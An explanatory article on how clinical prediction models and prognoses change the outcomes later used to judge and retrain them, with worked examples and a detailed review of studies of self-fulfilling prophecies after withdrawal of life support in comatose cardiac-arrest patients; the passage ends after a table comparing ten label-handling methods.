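# When model-guided interventions corrupt the outcome labels used to retrain the next model

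## How a prediction changes the outcome it is later judged by

A predictive model uses facts about a person to estimate the probability that something will later happen to them. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may die or deteriorate, general practitioners use them to help decide who should take a statin, and banks use them to set loan terms. Developers build these models from past cases, each of which pairs a person's characteristics with an outcome label, the recorded result (died, admitted, repaid). They use a fitting procedure to search for the rule that best predicts the labels from the characteristics.

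Once a model is in use, its owners compare its predictions with recorded outcomes and, after some years, train a successor on the newer records. Both practices assume that the outcomes would have been the same if nobody had seen the predictions. This is true of weather forecasts, since predicting rain doesn't affect whether it rains. But when a hospital installs a model to predict shock so that staff can prevent it, the predictions are meant to change the outcome. An outcome label is contaminated if it would have been different had the model not changed what people did.

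### From the score to the next model

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for ward patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model behind it predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will become dangerously low within the next six hours. Suppose it gives one patient a high probability, and a doctor who sees the score on a screen gives fluids and hydrocortisone at once. The patient's blood pressure holds, and the hospital's database stores "no low blood pressure". A developer later uses that entry, along with thousands of others, to fit the next version of the model.

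The problem begins when the database stores this patient's outcome, because the label is identical to that of a patient with the same readings who was never in danger. The database may well list the fluids and the drug, but it does not record what the blood pressure would have done without them. No one can observe that counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person under an action that nobody took.

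A prediction changes the label only if someone reads the score, the doctor then gives a treatment they would not otherwise have given, and that treatment affects the outcome. Contamination is therefore heaviest where the warning system works as the hospital wants, with staff heeding the model and having an effective treatment to give.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

In the sepsis case, the prediction is self-defeating because it triggers treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. The database then records a correct warning as a false alarm. Someone who later checks the model finds few bad outcomes among the many patients with high scores and concludes that the model overestimates risk. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models with the most successful interventions may have the lowest measured accuracy, and that clinicians may lose trust in a model and stop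 using it while it is preventing harm.

A self-fulfilling prediction triggers an action that brings the predicted outcome about. The same paper gives an invented but realistic example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs have failed. A hospital reasonably decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose chance of survival is under 10%, because the treatment is costly and has serious complications. A model fitted to records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient therefore goes without ECMO and dies. When developers refit the model in 2025, all the transplant patients in the records went without ECMO, and their predicted survival drops to 0%.

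The 9% may have been too low for this patient, or may have become too low as ECMO technology improved over those five years. Nobody will find out, because only a transplant patient who received ECMO and lived could have refuted the prediction, and the policy ensured that there would be no such patient. A bad model looks good here because using it removes the evidence against it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way while still ranking them by risk as well as before, or better.

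Whether a prediction helps prevent or cause the outcome it forecasts depends on what people do with the score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) compares two hospital models. One forecasts readmission after discharge, and a high score prompts a follow-up that keeps the patient at home. The other forecasts death, and a high score can prompt doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The same mortality score could work either way, depending on whether a ward responds with more care or less. Self-fulfilling predictions are probably harder to catch, because false alarms annoy people and somebody eventually investigates them, while nobody has a reason to investigate predictions that keep coming true.

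### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its model flags 200 of them as high-risk. Without the model, 80 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 800 would deteriorate. With the model, staff treat all 200 flagged patients. The treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80 and harms nobody, and care for the unflagged patients doesn't change.

| Group | Patients | Would deteriorate without the model | Deteriorate with the model in use |
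|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| Not flagged | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) |

The database records only the last column. A developer who fits a new model to these data will find that patients of the flagged kind deteriorate 20% of the time, although their risk without the model is 40%. The database also has 160 flagged patients who stayed well. Of these, 120 would have stayed well anyway and 40 stayed well because of the warning, but all 160 have the same label.

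The old model suffers as well. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who turn out to be true cases, appears to be 20% when it was really 40%. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flagged, appears to be 40 out of 60 instead of 80 out of 100. (Correcting such figures takes extra data or extra assumptions.)

Suppose the hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 30%, and it replaces the old model with the new one. The new model puts the flagged group's risk at 20%, below the threshold, so staff stop treating these patients. Among the next 200 of them, 80 deteriorate, including 40 who would not have deteriorated if the old model had still been in use. This is an example of naive updating, which means fitting a new model to data gathered while the old one was guiding action, without correcting for that influence, and then replacing the old model with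 the new one.

The effect is reversed if the flag leads staff to withhold a treatment that patients would otherwise have had. Suppose 40 of the 120 flagged patients who would have stayed well deteriorate without it. The database then has 120 events among the 200 flagged patients, so the positive predictive value appears to be 60% instead of the true 40%. The model's score is higher only because withholding treatment made 40 more patients ill.

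### Two different risks

The new model's 20% correctly estimates a different quantity from the one the hospital meant to estimate. Some notation helps to distinguish the quantities.

Y is the outcome, 1 if a patient deteriorates and 0 if not, and X is everything the model takes as input about the patient. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among patients with characteristics X. Because Y is always 0 or 1, this average is the proportion of those patients who deteriorate, which is their risk. Developers estimate this risk when they fit a first model, before any score is in use. For the flagged patients it is 0.40.

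Developers who fit a second model after the first has gone into use estimate something else, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, set out. Their target has become

E[Y | X, do(show the score)],

which for the flagged patients is 0.20. The word "do" marks an action that somebody carries out, as opposed to a fact that somebody observes. Here the action is to compute the score and send it to people who can respond to it. The notation matters because the score adds no information of its own. It is a function of X, so a statistician who already has X learns nothing more about a patient from the score. A doctor who sees it may nonetheless do something different, and that opens a second route by which X affects Y: through the score and the treatment it prompts. In the language of causal inference, as *Anticipating Performativity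 by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) puts it, putting a predictive model to use is itself an intervention.

If doctors receive every patient's score, the original E[Y | X] becomes a counterfactual quantity, because there are no patients left whose outcomes occurred without the score. One remedy Liley and colleagues discuss is a hold-out set, a group of people whose scores nobody computes or shows.

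They also describe how the error affects individual predictors. Suppose a risk score for emergency admission shows that a certain drug raises the risk. Doctors read the scores and take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. An analyst then fits a new score using the patients' characteristics from before the doctors acted and their outcomes from afterwards. The data record these patients as taking the drug and mostly staying out of hospital, so the new score understates the drug's danger. Yearly influenza vaccination is a simpler example. High risk leads to mass vaccination, which lowers the measured risk, and a naive reader of the new figures might conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary. If a health service repeatedly replaces a score this way, the score may even swing between two values without settling.

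Neither of these risks is the risk without any treatment. The risk without the model is the probability of the outcome under usual care, which already includes whatever doctors do on their own judgement. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case in which a model of death from pneumonia, meant to identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home, assigned low risk to people with asthma. These patients had done well in the past because hospitals had given them intensive care, so sending them home because of the score would have removed the reason it was low. Doctors' ordinary decisions had affected those outcome labels without any earlier model being involved. A model in use adds another source of the same distortion, this time created by the model's owners.

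### Drift and missing outcomes

Most people who run predictive models expect performance to decline over time, which they call drift. For example, the population ages or a laboratory changes its equipment, and the old relation between characteristics and outcomes no longer holds. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and found that none maintained its validation performance. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, often worsened before the models' ability to rank patients did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late input data, than with changes in the patients.

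Fybish and Susnjak call changes of that kind exogenous, since they come from outside the model, and changes caused by the model's own use endogenous. The vocabulary is not settled, and Balcarcel and colleagues call the endogenous kind "model drift". The distinction matters because the usual response to drift is to refit the model to recent data. This is sensible when the world has changed for other reasons, but if outcomes changed because staff acted on the model, refitting builds the effect of their actions into the next model as though it were a fact about the patients. Both kinds of change can produce the same symptom, fewer events than the model predicted.

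Heart-risk scores can become less accurate both through drift and through their own use. The meta-analysis *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* found that these American scores, which rest partly on data from the 1970s, now predict too many heart attacks and strokes, most of all in high-risk people. One likely explanation is wider use of statins, which were introduced in 1987. Statins would have arrived without the scores, so their effect is partly drift. But doctors also use scores of this type to choose who gets statins, and to that extent the scores have helped prevent the events they predicted. The evidence does not show how much each contributed. The reviewers expected the overprediction to grow over the years as treatment spread, but could not confirm this statistically.

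Selective labels are a different problem, in which the outcome never occurs or nobody sees it. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. Where the software would have decided differently from a human loan officer, he could look up whether the borrower repaid only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused applications had no repayment record.

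Lending can produce both missing and contaminated labels at once. If a bank rejects an applicant, it never observes whether that person would have repaid. If it grants the loan at a very high interest rate because a model predicted default, and the applicant then defaults because of that rate, the recorded default is a contaminated label. Both cases lack a counterfactual outcome, but an analyst can count the missing labels, while a contaminated label looks like any other entry.

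### Victims of their own success

The general idea is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. Such a forecast is accurate, but it is little help to a doctor, who needs to know what will happen if nobody acts.

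Medical writers recognized parts of this problem early. van Geloven and colleagues quote a remark from 1987 that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action", and Cheong-See, Allotey and colleagues (2016) wrote of a "treatment paradox" in *Prediction models in obstetrics*. The review *Treatment use in prognostic model research* explains that when study participants receive the treatment a model is meant to guide, a newly built model underestimates the untreated risk, and an existing model appears to overestimate it.

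In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that prognostic models would become victims of their own success. They wrote that the more effective a model and its accompanying interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting may not be the best response. They proposed modelling the interventions together with the outcome and closely monitoring models in use. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) responded in the same journal with a letter, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*. They agreed about the problem but thought the proposed solution was too weak, because adding treatments to an ordinary regression does not show what would happen without them, particularly when treatment changes over time in response to the patient's condition. They argued that a model used for alerts should estimate the risk if nobody intervenes.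 A model that estimates anything else will class high-risk patients as low-risk because similar patients received help in the past, and updating a successful model makes this worse. Sperrin and colleagues favoured continuous updating, provided that developers combine it with causal methods. Without those methods, more frequent updates would only bring the contaminated labels into the model sooner.

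## Coma after cardiac arrest: when withdrawing life support confirms the prognosis

Predictions that doctors make without software can also be self-fulfilling. By the time a medical team restarts a stopped heart, the patient's brain has usually gone without oxygen for some minutes, and many patients reach intensive care in a coma. Some wake within days. Doctors try to predict whether the others will ever regain consciousness. If they think it very unlikely, they and the family may decide on withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST), which means stopping ventilation or other life support. The patient then dies, and the hospital records a poor outcome, as the doctors had predicted.

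Here a clinician following a guideline makes the prediction, but the feedback loop is the same as with software. Researchers use the recorded deaths to judge the prognostic tests and write the next guideline. *Part 11* (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline on care after cardiac arrest, attributes most deaths from brain injury in these patients to withdrawal of life support based on a poor prognosis. It also warns that self-fulfilling prophecy biases many studies of prognosis, and its own recommendations have to rely on those studies.

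### Two signs after three days

Doctors wait before making the prediction, because sedatives can linger in the body and make the brain injury look worse than it is. In its 2025 guideline, which follows the European one, Resuscitation Council UK advises them to consider a formal prognosis if the patient is still unconscious 72 hours or more after the heart restarted. A poor outcome is likely if at least two of these six signs are present:

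| Test | Unfavourable sign | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | No pupil reaction to light and no blink when a doctor touches the eye, at 72 hours or later | The brainstem |
| EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) | Almost no activity, or bursts separated by near-silence, after 24 hours | The cortex, the brain's outer layer |
| Evoked potentials | No response on either side of the cortex to stimulation of a nerve in the arm, at 24 hours or later | Whether signals from the body reach the cortex |
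| NSE (neuron-specific enolase) in the blood | Above 60 micrograms per litre at 48 or 72 hours | A protein that injured nerve cells release |
| Observation of movement | Persistent jerking of the muscles within 72 hours | Disturbed brain activity |
| CT or MRI scan | Widespread injury from lack of oxygen | Swelling and damaged tissue |

Any one of these can mislead. Sedatives can produce the burst pattern on an EEG, and damaged red blood cells can raise the NSE level. Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues studied 127 patients in Berlin who had been off continuous sedation for at least a day (*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, 2021). A nearly flat EEG wrongly pointed to a poor outcome once, in a 67-year-old woman, and an NSE level above 90 did so once too. According to *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac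 Arrest Trials*, which compares the rules, the German Society of Neurology asks for three signs before doctors call further treatment futile.

In this field a positive test predicts a poor outcome, so a false positive is a patient whom the tests mark as hopeless but who would recover. Because this mistake can lead to a patient's death, doctors want specificity, the share of recovering patients whom the tests do not mark as hopeless, to be as close to 100% as possible. In return, they accept that the tests will miss many patients who do badly.

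A poor prognosis need not lead to withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST). Resuscitation Council UK asks doctors to discuss prognosis and WLST separately, and to consider the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes before deciding on WLST. But a family that hears there is almost no chance of recovery will naturally give that a lot of weight.

### An error rate of 10% that looks like 1%

Suppose tests classify 100 patients as hopeless, but 10 of them would recover if life support continued. Doctors withdraw support from 90 of the 100. They can't tell who would recover, so those 90 include about 9 of the 10.

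| Flagged patients | Number | Would recover with continued support | Recorded as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support withdrawn | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| Support continued | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 1 |

An analyst who reads the records finds that one "hopeless" patient in 100 recovered and reports an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 10%. If e is the true error rate and w is the share of flagged patients whose support doctors withdraw, the recorded error rate is e × (1 − w), as long as withdrawal is unrelated to who would recover. If doctors withdraw support from every flagged patient, the recorded error rate is zero whatever the value of e, so a perfect record from such a hospital is no evidence that its tests are good.

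Studies of prognosis usually report the false positive rate instead, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of patients who recover. Suppose another 40 patients recover and were never flagged. The true false positive rate is then 10 out of 50, or 20%, but the recorded rate is 1 out of 41, or 2.4%. Specificity appears to be almost 98% when it is really 80%.

The same records would make a better test look worse. If a new scan correctly identified all ten patients who would recover with continued life support, the records would show nine of them dead, and the scan would seem to have been wrong about those nine. Its developers would probably abandon it or adjust it until it agreed with the old tests.

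In this example, leaving out the patients whose support doctors withdrew gives the correct error rate of 10%, since one of the remaining ten recovers. But that works only because withdrawal had nothing to do with the patients' prospects. If doctors continued support for the patients who looked most promising, four of the ten might recover. An analyst who left out the other 90 would then report an error rate of 40%, and one who kept everybody would report 4%. Real doctors presumably choose this way to some extent, so whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how the analyst handles the withdrawals.

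### Mistakes that leave no trace

The ethics paper *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy. A transformative prophecy changes the outcome, while an operative one changes only how the outcome comes about, because the patient would have done badly anyway. In the example above, nine of the 90 withdrawals are transformative and 81 are operative. Ethicists and clinicians have mostly worried about the nine, since those patients die when they could have recovered. Mertens and colleagues argue that all 90 cases are uninformative for research. Nobody can tell which nine of the labels are contaminated.

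Wrongly optimistic predictions are much easier to notice than wrongly pessimistic ones. Doctors continue support, the patient stays unconscious or wakes with severe disability, and the staff and family see the result. Mertens and colleagues think this imbalance may gradually make doctors more pessimistic, because they often see the suffering that follows excessive hope but never see the recoveries that would have happened if support had continued. They did not measure this effect, but it is plausible.

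Mertens and colleagues also describe how the hidden errors carry over into evaluations of new tests. Even when researchers withhold a new test's results from the treating doctors, those doctors still base their decisions on older tests. A false positive on an older test can lead them to withdraw life support, and researchers then score the new test against the resulting death. By one estimate the paper cites, even absent evoked potentials, a widely accepted sign of a poor outcome, have a false positive rate of 7.7%.

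If the treating doctors see a poor result from the new test, they may withdraw life support because of it, and the patient's death then directly confirms the prediction. In a review of 73 prognostic studies, only nine reported withholding the results from the treating doctors. Withholding them is not always possible or right, since an EEG can also reveal seizures that need treatment. Once a new test is in routine use, its mistakes enter the data that developers use to refine it, including training data for machine-learning models.

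The direct way to find the true error rate would be to continue support for everyone with a poor prognosis and count the recoveries. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a grave moral risk, because it would keep many people alive in a condition that they and their families wanted to avoid. Good care may therefore require withdrawing support, which destroys the evidence of whether the patient would have recovered. Mertens and colleagues object morally to doctors who won't acknowledge that the decision settled an outcome that had been uncertain. They don't consider withdrawal wrong in itself, even when the prediction behind it later turns out to be false, because doctors have to act on the best evidence they have.

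### What experts think would have happened

Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers have had to estimate the missing outcomes. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to judge them case by case. They started with 2,391 patients treated at one Pittsburgh centre between 2010 and 2022, all unresponsive after their hearts restarted. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, either brain death or discharge without signs of consciousness.

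That left 1,431 patients, 60% of the total, whose outcome with full treatment was uncertain. The paper's abstract describes all of them as deaths after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy, but according to the detailed figures, 867 died after withdrawal for neurological reasons and 564 died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included the second group because doctors may have held back treatments such as kidney support without recording the decision.

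Thirty-eight experts from several countries reviewed the cases by video, three or four at a time, using the original brain scans and EEG recordings. Each expert separately estimated the patient's probability of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert put it this high | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
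| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

A case counts toward the 63.8% if even one expert in a group of three or four gave the patient at least a 1% chance of recovery. The median estimate was below 1%. If each of the 227 patients on whom the experts agreed had exactly a 1% chance, about two of them would have recovered. Both figures describe patients with some chance of recovery, and neither is close to the number who would have survived.

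In 518 cases (36.2%), every expert put the chance of recovery below 1%, and researchers could reasonably record those deaths as poor outcomes. In another 686 cases (47.9%), almost half of the uncertain deaths, the experts had the full file but disagreed about whether the patient had even a 1% chance.

A weakness of the design is that the experts knew the patients had died, and hindsight tends to make an outcome look inevitable. The experts had also learned to make prognoses in a setting where every death after WLST appears to confirm the doctor's prediction. Both probably pushed their estimates down. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave slightly lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they shared its habits or because the outsiders were less confident. However, the seven-level scale may have led some experts to choose higher levels.

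Elmer and colleagues checked the experts' judgement by including 30 patients who had recovered, with the outcome hidden. The median estimate for these patients was the highest category, above 50%, and no expert chose a category below 25–50%. So the experts could recognise a patient who was going to do well. There were no observed outcomes to test whether they could also tell a patient with no chance from one with a 5% chance.

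The timing of withdrawals in Pittsburgh is an objective reason for concern. Half of the neurological withdrawals happened within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter happened within 37 hours, about half the wait that guidelines recommend. Among the patients who recovered, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake. Some patients therefore lost life support well before the point at which others woke.

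Researchers could avoid relying on opinion by calculating the lowest and highest possible recovery rates. Counting every uncertain case as a poor outcome gives 26%, and counting every one as a good outcome gives 86%. The true rate must lie between them, but Elmer and colleagues rightly call that range too broad to be useful.

### Patients whose doctors continued support

In some places law or custom makes withdrawal rare, so researchers can observe what happens to patients with a poor prognosis. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of patients from such places, one from South Korea and one from Italy, with 497 patients from two large trials of temperature control. Doctors had withdrawn life support from these 497 patients for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest.

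Lagebrant and colleagues compared the patients using propensity score matching. They estimated each patient's probability of WLST from factors such as age, the cause of the arrest and the time it took to restart the heart. They then paired each trial patient, where they could, with a Korean or Italian patient who had a similar probability and the same number of unfavourable signs. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

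Of the 497 trial patients, 303 met the guideline's threshold of two or more unfavourable signs. Lagebrant and colleagues matched 133 of them with Korean patients and 69 with Italian patients. Nobody in either comparison had a good outcome. The trial patients all died, while 15% of the matched Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones survived with severe disability. Withdrawal therefore changed what happened to some of these patients but not their outcome label, because researchers in this field usually count death and severe disability together as "poor". If a developer trained a model to predict death alone, the same withdrawals would contaminate its labels.

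Finding no good outcomes is convincing only if the group is large. When an event happens to none of n people, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for its true rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Including unmatched patients, the Korean and Italian groups contained 413 people with two or more signs, none of whom had a good outcome, so the true rate of good recovery among such patients is probably below about 0.7%.

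*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question in Germany, where withdrawal is common. It followed 101 patients at eight hospitals who were still comatose three days after the arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw support in the first 28 days. After a year, 33 had a good outcome and 68 a poor one, including 43 who had died. The study assessed prognosis with reflexes, EEG, evoked potentials and NSE, using a stricter NSE threshold of 90, but did not use brain imaging. Sixteen patients had two or more unfavourable markers at their last tests within 14 days, and none of them had a good outcome.

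With only 16 patients, the true rate could be almost 19% by the rule of thumb, so this result mainly adds support to the Korean and Italian one. The German data are more informative about timing. When Goetze and colleagues used only tests from the first seven days, one of the 15 patients with two or more markers had a good outcome. This patient had absent reflexes and a very abnormal EEG in the first week, but no unfavourable markers in the second. Using each patient's first test instead of the last raised the false positive rate from 3% to 18% for reflexes and from 0% to 10% for EEG. Two signs on day four are probably weaker evidence than if both are still present a week later.

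Excluding patients whose life support was withdrawn early brings back the selection problem from the 100-patient example. Goetze and colleagues found that the 39 patients they had excluded had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care. Evoked potentials were absent in 48% of the excluded patients, compared with 7% of the included patients with a poor outcome. A statistical model fitted to the included patients put the probability of a poor outcome at 90% or higher for 27 of 30 excluded patients. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors had not withdrawn support from people who could have recovered.

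That argument is only partly persuasive. The doctors knew the test results when they decided whether to continue life support, so we would expect the excluded patients to have bad ones. Few of the included patients had results bad enough to show what happens to such people under continued care. But this selection makes the zero more reassuring. If doctors continued support mainly for the more promising patients, the 16 with two or more markers had better prospects than most, and still none of them did well.

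Another bias works in the opposite direction. Doctors and families could still limit treatment after day 28, and Goetze and colleagues did not systematically record these decisions or the causes of death. Somewhat reassuringly, Doerrfuss and colleagues report that doctors in Berlin continued life support for a number of patients despite poor findings, and that long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries.

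### One unfavourable sign or none

The results differ for patients who do not meet the two-sign rule. Lagebrant and colleagues also matched trial patients with 298 Korean patients and 166 Italian patients, regardless of how many signs they had. At most one trial patient (0.3%) had a good outcome, compared with 55 of the Korean patients (18%) and 43 of the Italian patients (26%).

The paper's abstract gives these percentages for patients with an "indeterminate" prognosis, defined as one unfavourable sign or none, but the full results show that they cover all matched patients, about half of whom had two or more signs. No matched patient with two or more signs had a good outcome, so the rate among those with an indeterminate prognosis must be higher than the abstract suggests. It works out at 55 of 148 Koreans (37%) and 43 of 94 Italians (46%). Some of these patients had undergone fewer than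 two of the tests, so the uncertainty about their prognosis came more from missing tests than from unclear results.

For roughly four in ten of the 497 withdrawals, researchers later found fewer than two unfavourable signs.

Matching can balance only what researchers have measured. Doctors may have withdrawn life support because of signs they saw at the bedside that no database records, in which case the trial patients were sicker than their matched partners. The matching variables also don't include whether the patient was still in a coma on the day of the decision. Withdrawal typically took place about six days after the arrest, and if some of the Korean and Italian partners had already woken by then, the comparison exaggerates the harm.

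Differences in testing may have the opposite effect. The matched Korean patients had a median of two tests, and the trial patients had a median of four. A Korean patient with one recorded sign could easily have had another that nobody tested for. In that case, the matched Korean patients would be sicker than they appear, and the harm would be larger than the comparison suggests.

Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 85 to 88 of the 497 patients would have had a good outcome with continued support. That estimate is uncertain, but their comparison of the full groups, including patients whose support continued, doesn't refute it. After matching, good outcomes were equally common in the trials and in the Korean and Italian groups, at 31–32%, although the trial patients should have done worse if withdrawal prevented many recoveries. The expected gap is only about three percentage points, because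 the 85 to 88 patients are spread over 2,768 eligible trial patients. Differences in patients and care between countries could hide a gap of that size.

The German study provides a separate check because all of its patients were still comatose on day three. Among those with at least two markers tested in the first week, 24 of 53 with no unfavourable marker had a good outcome, as did five of 18 with one. The combined rate, 29 of 71 (41%), is close to the Korean and Italian figures. It may be too high for patients who had WLST, since the study excluded people with worse test results. Even so, it casts doubt on the assumption that patients with at most one unfavourable marker who died after WLST were bound to have a poor outcome.

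Waiting longer does not remove the problem by itself. In the trials, 71% of the patients with earlier withdrawals had two or more signs, compared with 54% of those whose doctors withdrew support after the median time of 143 hours. Good outcomes were also more common among the later group's matched partners (23–30%) than among the earlier group's (10–15%). Clear cases probably lead to early decisions, while unclear ones continue until some doctors and families stop life support without firm evidence in either direction. European guidelines advise continued observation and repeat testing for these unclear cases.

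### Which deaths can count as poor outcomes

The bias is therefore small for patients with at least two unfavourable signs, especially if the signs persist when doctors repeat the tests. A researcher who labels their deaths after WLST as poor outcomes will rarely be wrong. The bias is much larger for patients with one sign or none, and for those whose doctors withdrew support before the tests could be reliable. The share of patients with one sign or none who could have recovered well is very uncertain but may be as high as two in five, so the sensible label for their deaths is "unknown".

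Elmer and colleagues point out that most earlier research labelled every death after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST) as a poor outcome. They suggest that expert estimates could one day fill in the unknown outcomes, but they warn against simply averaging them, because experts may disagree for fundamentally different reasons. Mertens and colleagues would prefer data from countries where withdrawal is rare. Those data are better than opinions, but self-fulfilling prophecies may still affect them, because doctors who expect a patient to do badly may treat that patient less intensively even without withdrawing life support.

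Elmer and colleagues note that a family can reasonably choose to withdraw life support even when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely disability. But the family needs an accurate estimate of the chance of recovery to make that choice. In the 100-patient example, the hospital's records would lead a doctor to tell the family that the chance was 1% when it was actually 10%.

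## Training a coma-recovery model when most outcomes were never observed

A developer training a coma-recovery model must decide what it should learn from patients whose outcomes are unknown, and leaving them out is also a decision that affects the model. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) tested how much this decision matters, using the records of 2,676 patients treated at one American hospital after cardiac arrest. The outcome is known for 1,026 of them (38%), because doctors continued treatment and could see whether the patient regained consciousness and left hospital alive. The other 1,650 (62%) died after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST), though this group probably also includes deaths from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, as the Pittsburgh expert panel's cases did.

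Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models to predict recovery. Each was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each learned from the same 1,026 patients with known outcomes. The models differed only in how they handled the other 1,650 patients.

### Ten ways to handle a missing outcome

The simplest method is to drop the patients who died after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy. This gives an unbiased model only if outcomes are missing at random, and they aren't, because doctors withdraw support from patients who look worse. Inverse propensity weighting drops the same patients but reweights the rest. A separate model estimates each patient's probability of having a known outcome. If that probability is 25%, a patient whose outcome is known counts four times, to also represent three similar patients whose outcomes are missing. This works if every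 kind of patient has a real chance of continued treatment and if nothing outside the data influenced the doctors' decision. Schoeffer and colleagues report that neither condition holds in their data. Some patients had such clear signs of a poor prognosis that doctors would hardly ever have continued support, and families told doctors things that the database does not contain.

The third method, like most earlier research, labels every death after WLST as a failure to recover, which assumes the doctors were always right. Schoeffer and colleagues object that a developer who wants to improve on doctors' decisions can't consistently assume those decisions were perfect.

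Another way is to estimate the missing outcomes from the known ones. Nearest-neighbour imputation gives each patient who died after WLST the outcome of the most similar patient whose outcome is known. This assumes that the similarity measure captures what matters for recovery and that a close enough match exists. If doctors always withdraw support from a certain kind of patient, there is no close match, and the label comes from someone who was probably less ill.

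The remaining six methods use the expert panel's estimates of the chance of recovery, three for each of 1,428 deaths. The experts had chosen from a set of ranges, and Schoeffer and colleagues converted each choice to the top of its range, so "very small chance" (1% to 5%) became 5%. They then used the estimates in these ways:

- One model learns from all three estimates separately, each with a third of the usual weight. This treats every expert as equally credible, even when they contradict each other.
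- One learns from the average, which may mean little if the experts disagree for fundamental reasons.
- One learns from the highest estimate, on the assumption that the most hopeful expert is right.
- One uses only the cases where all three experts fall on the same side of 1%. It assumes that experts who agree are correct and that disputed cases contain nothing useful.
- Two use only the cases where all three put the chance at 1% or less, one of them with reweighting. They also assume that agreement means correctness. In return, they supply labels for the patients whose support doctors practically always withdraw, which is where reweighting alone breaks down.

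Nine of the ten methods require the developer to know which deaths followed withdrawal. The tenth, which labels all of these deaths as failures to recover, does not, and this may help explain its popularity. Hospital databases do not always record withdrawal in a usable form. Clive, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, trained models to find these deaths in the health records of two major hospitals. The models were almost perfect on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, but less dependable at the other.

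### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Schoeffer and colleagues first tested each model on patients with known outcomes whom it had not been trained on. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who recovered a higher score than a random patient who did not (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). They then applied the models to the patients who had died after WLST and counted those whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when considering withdrawal.

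| What the model learns from patients who died after WLST | AUROC, known outcomes | WLST patients at 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (dropped) | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Nothing, with the other patients reweighted | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| None would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Each expert's estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Average expert estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
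| Highest expert estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Expert estimates on the same side of 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Expert estimates all at 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with reweighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

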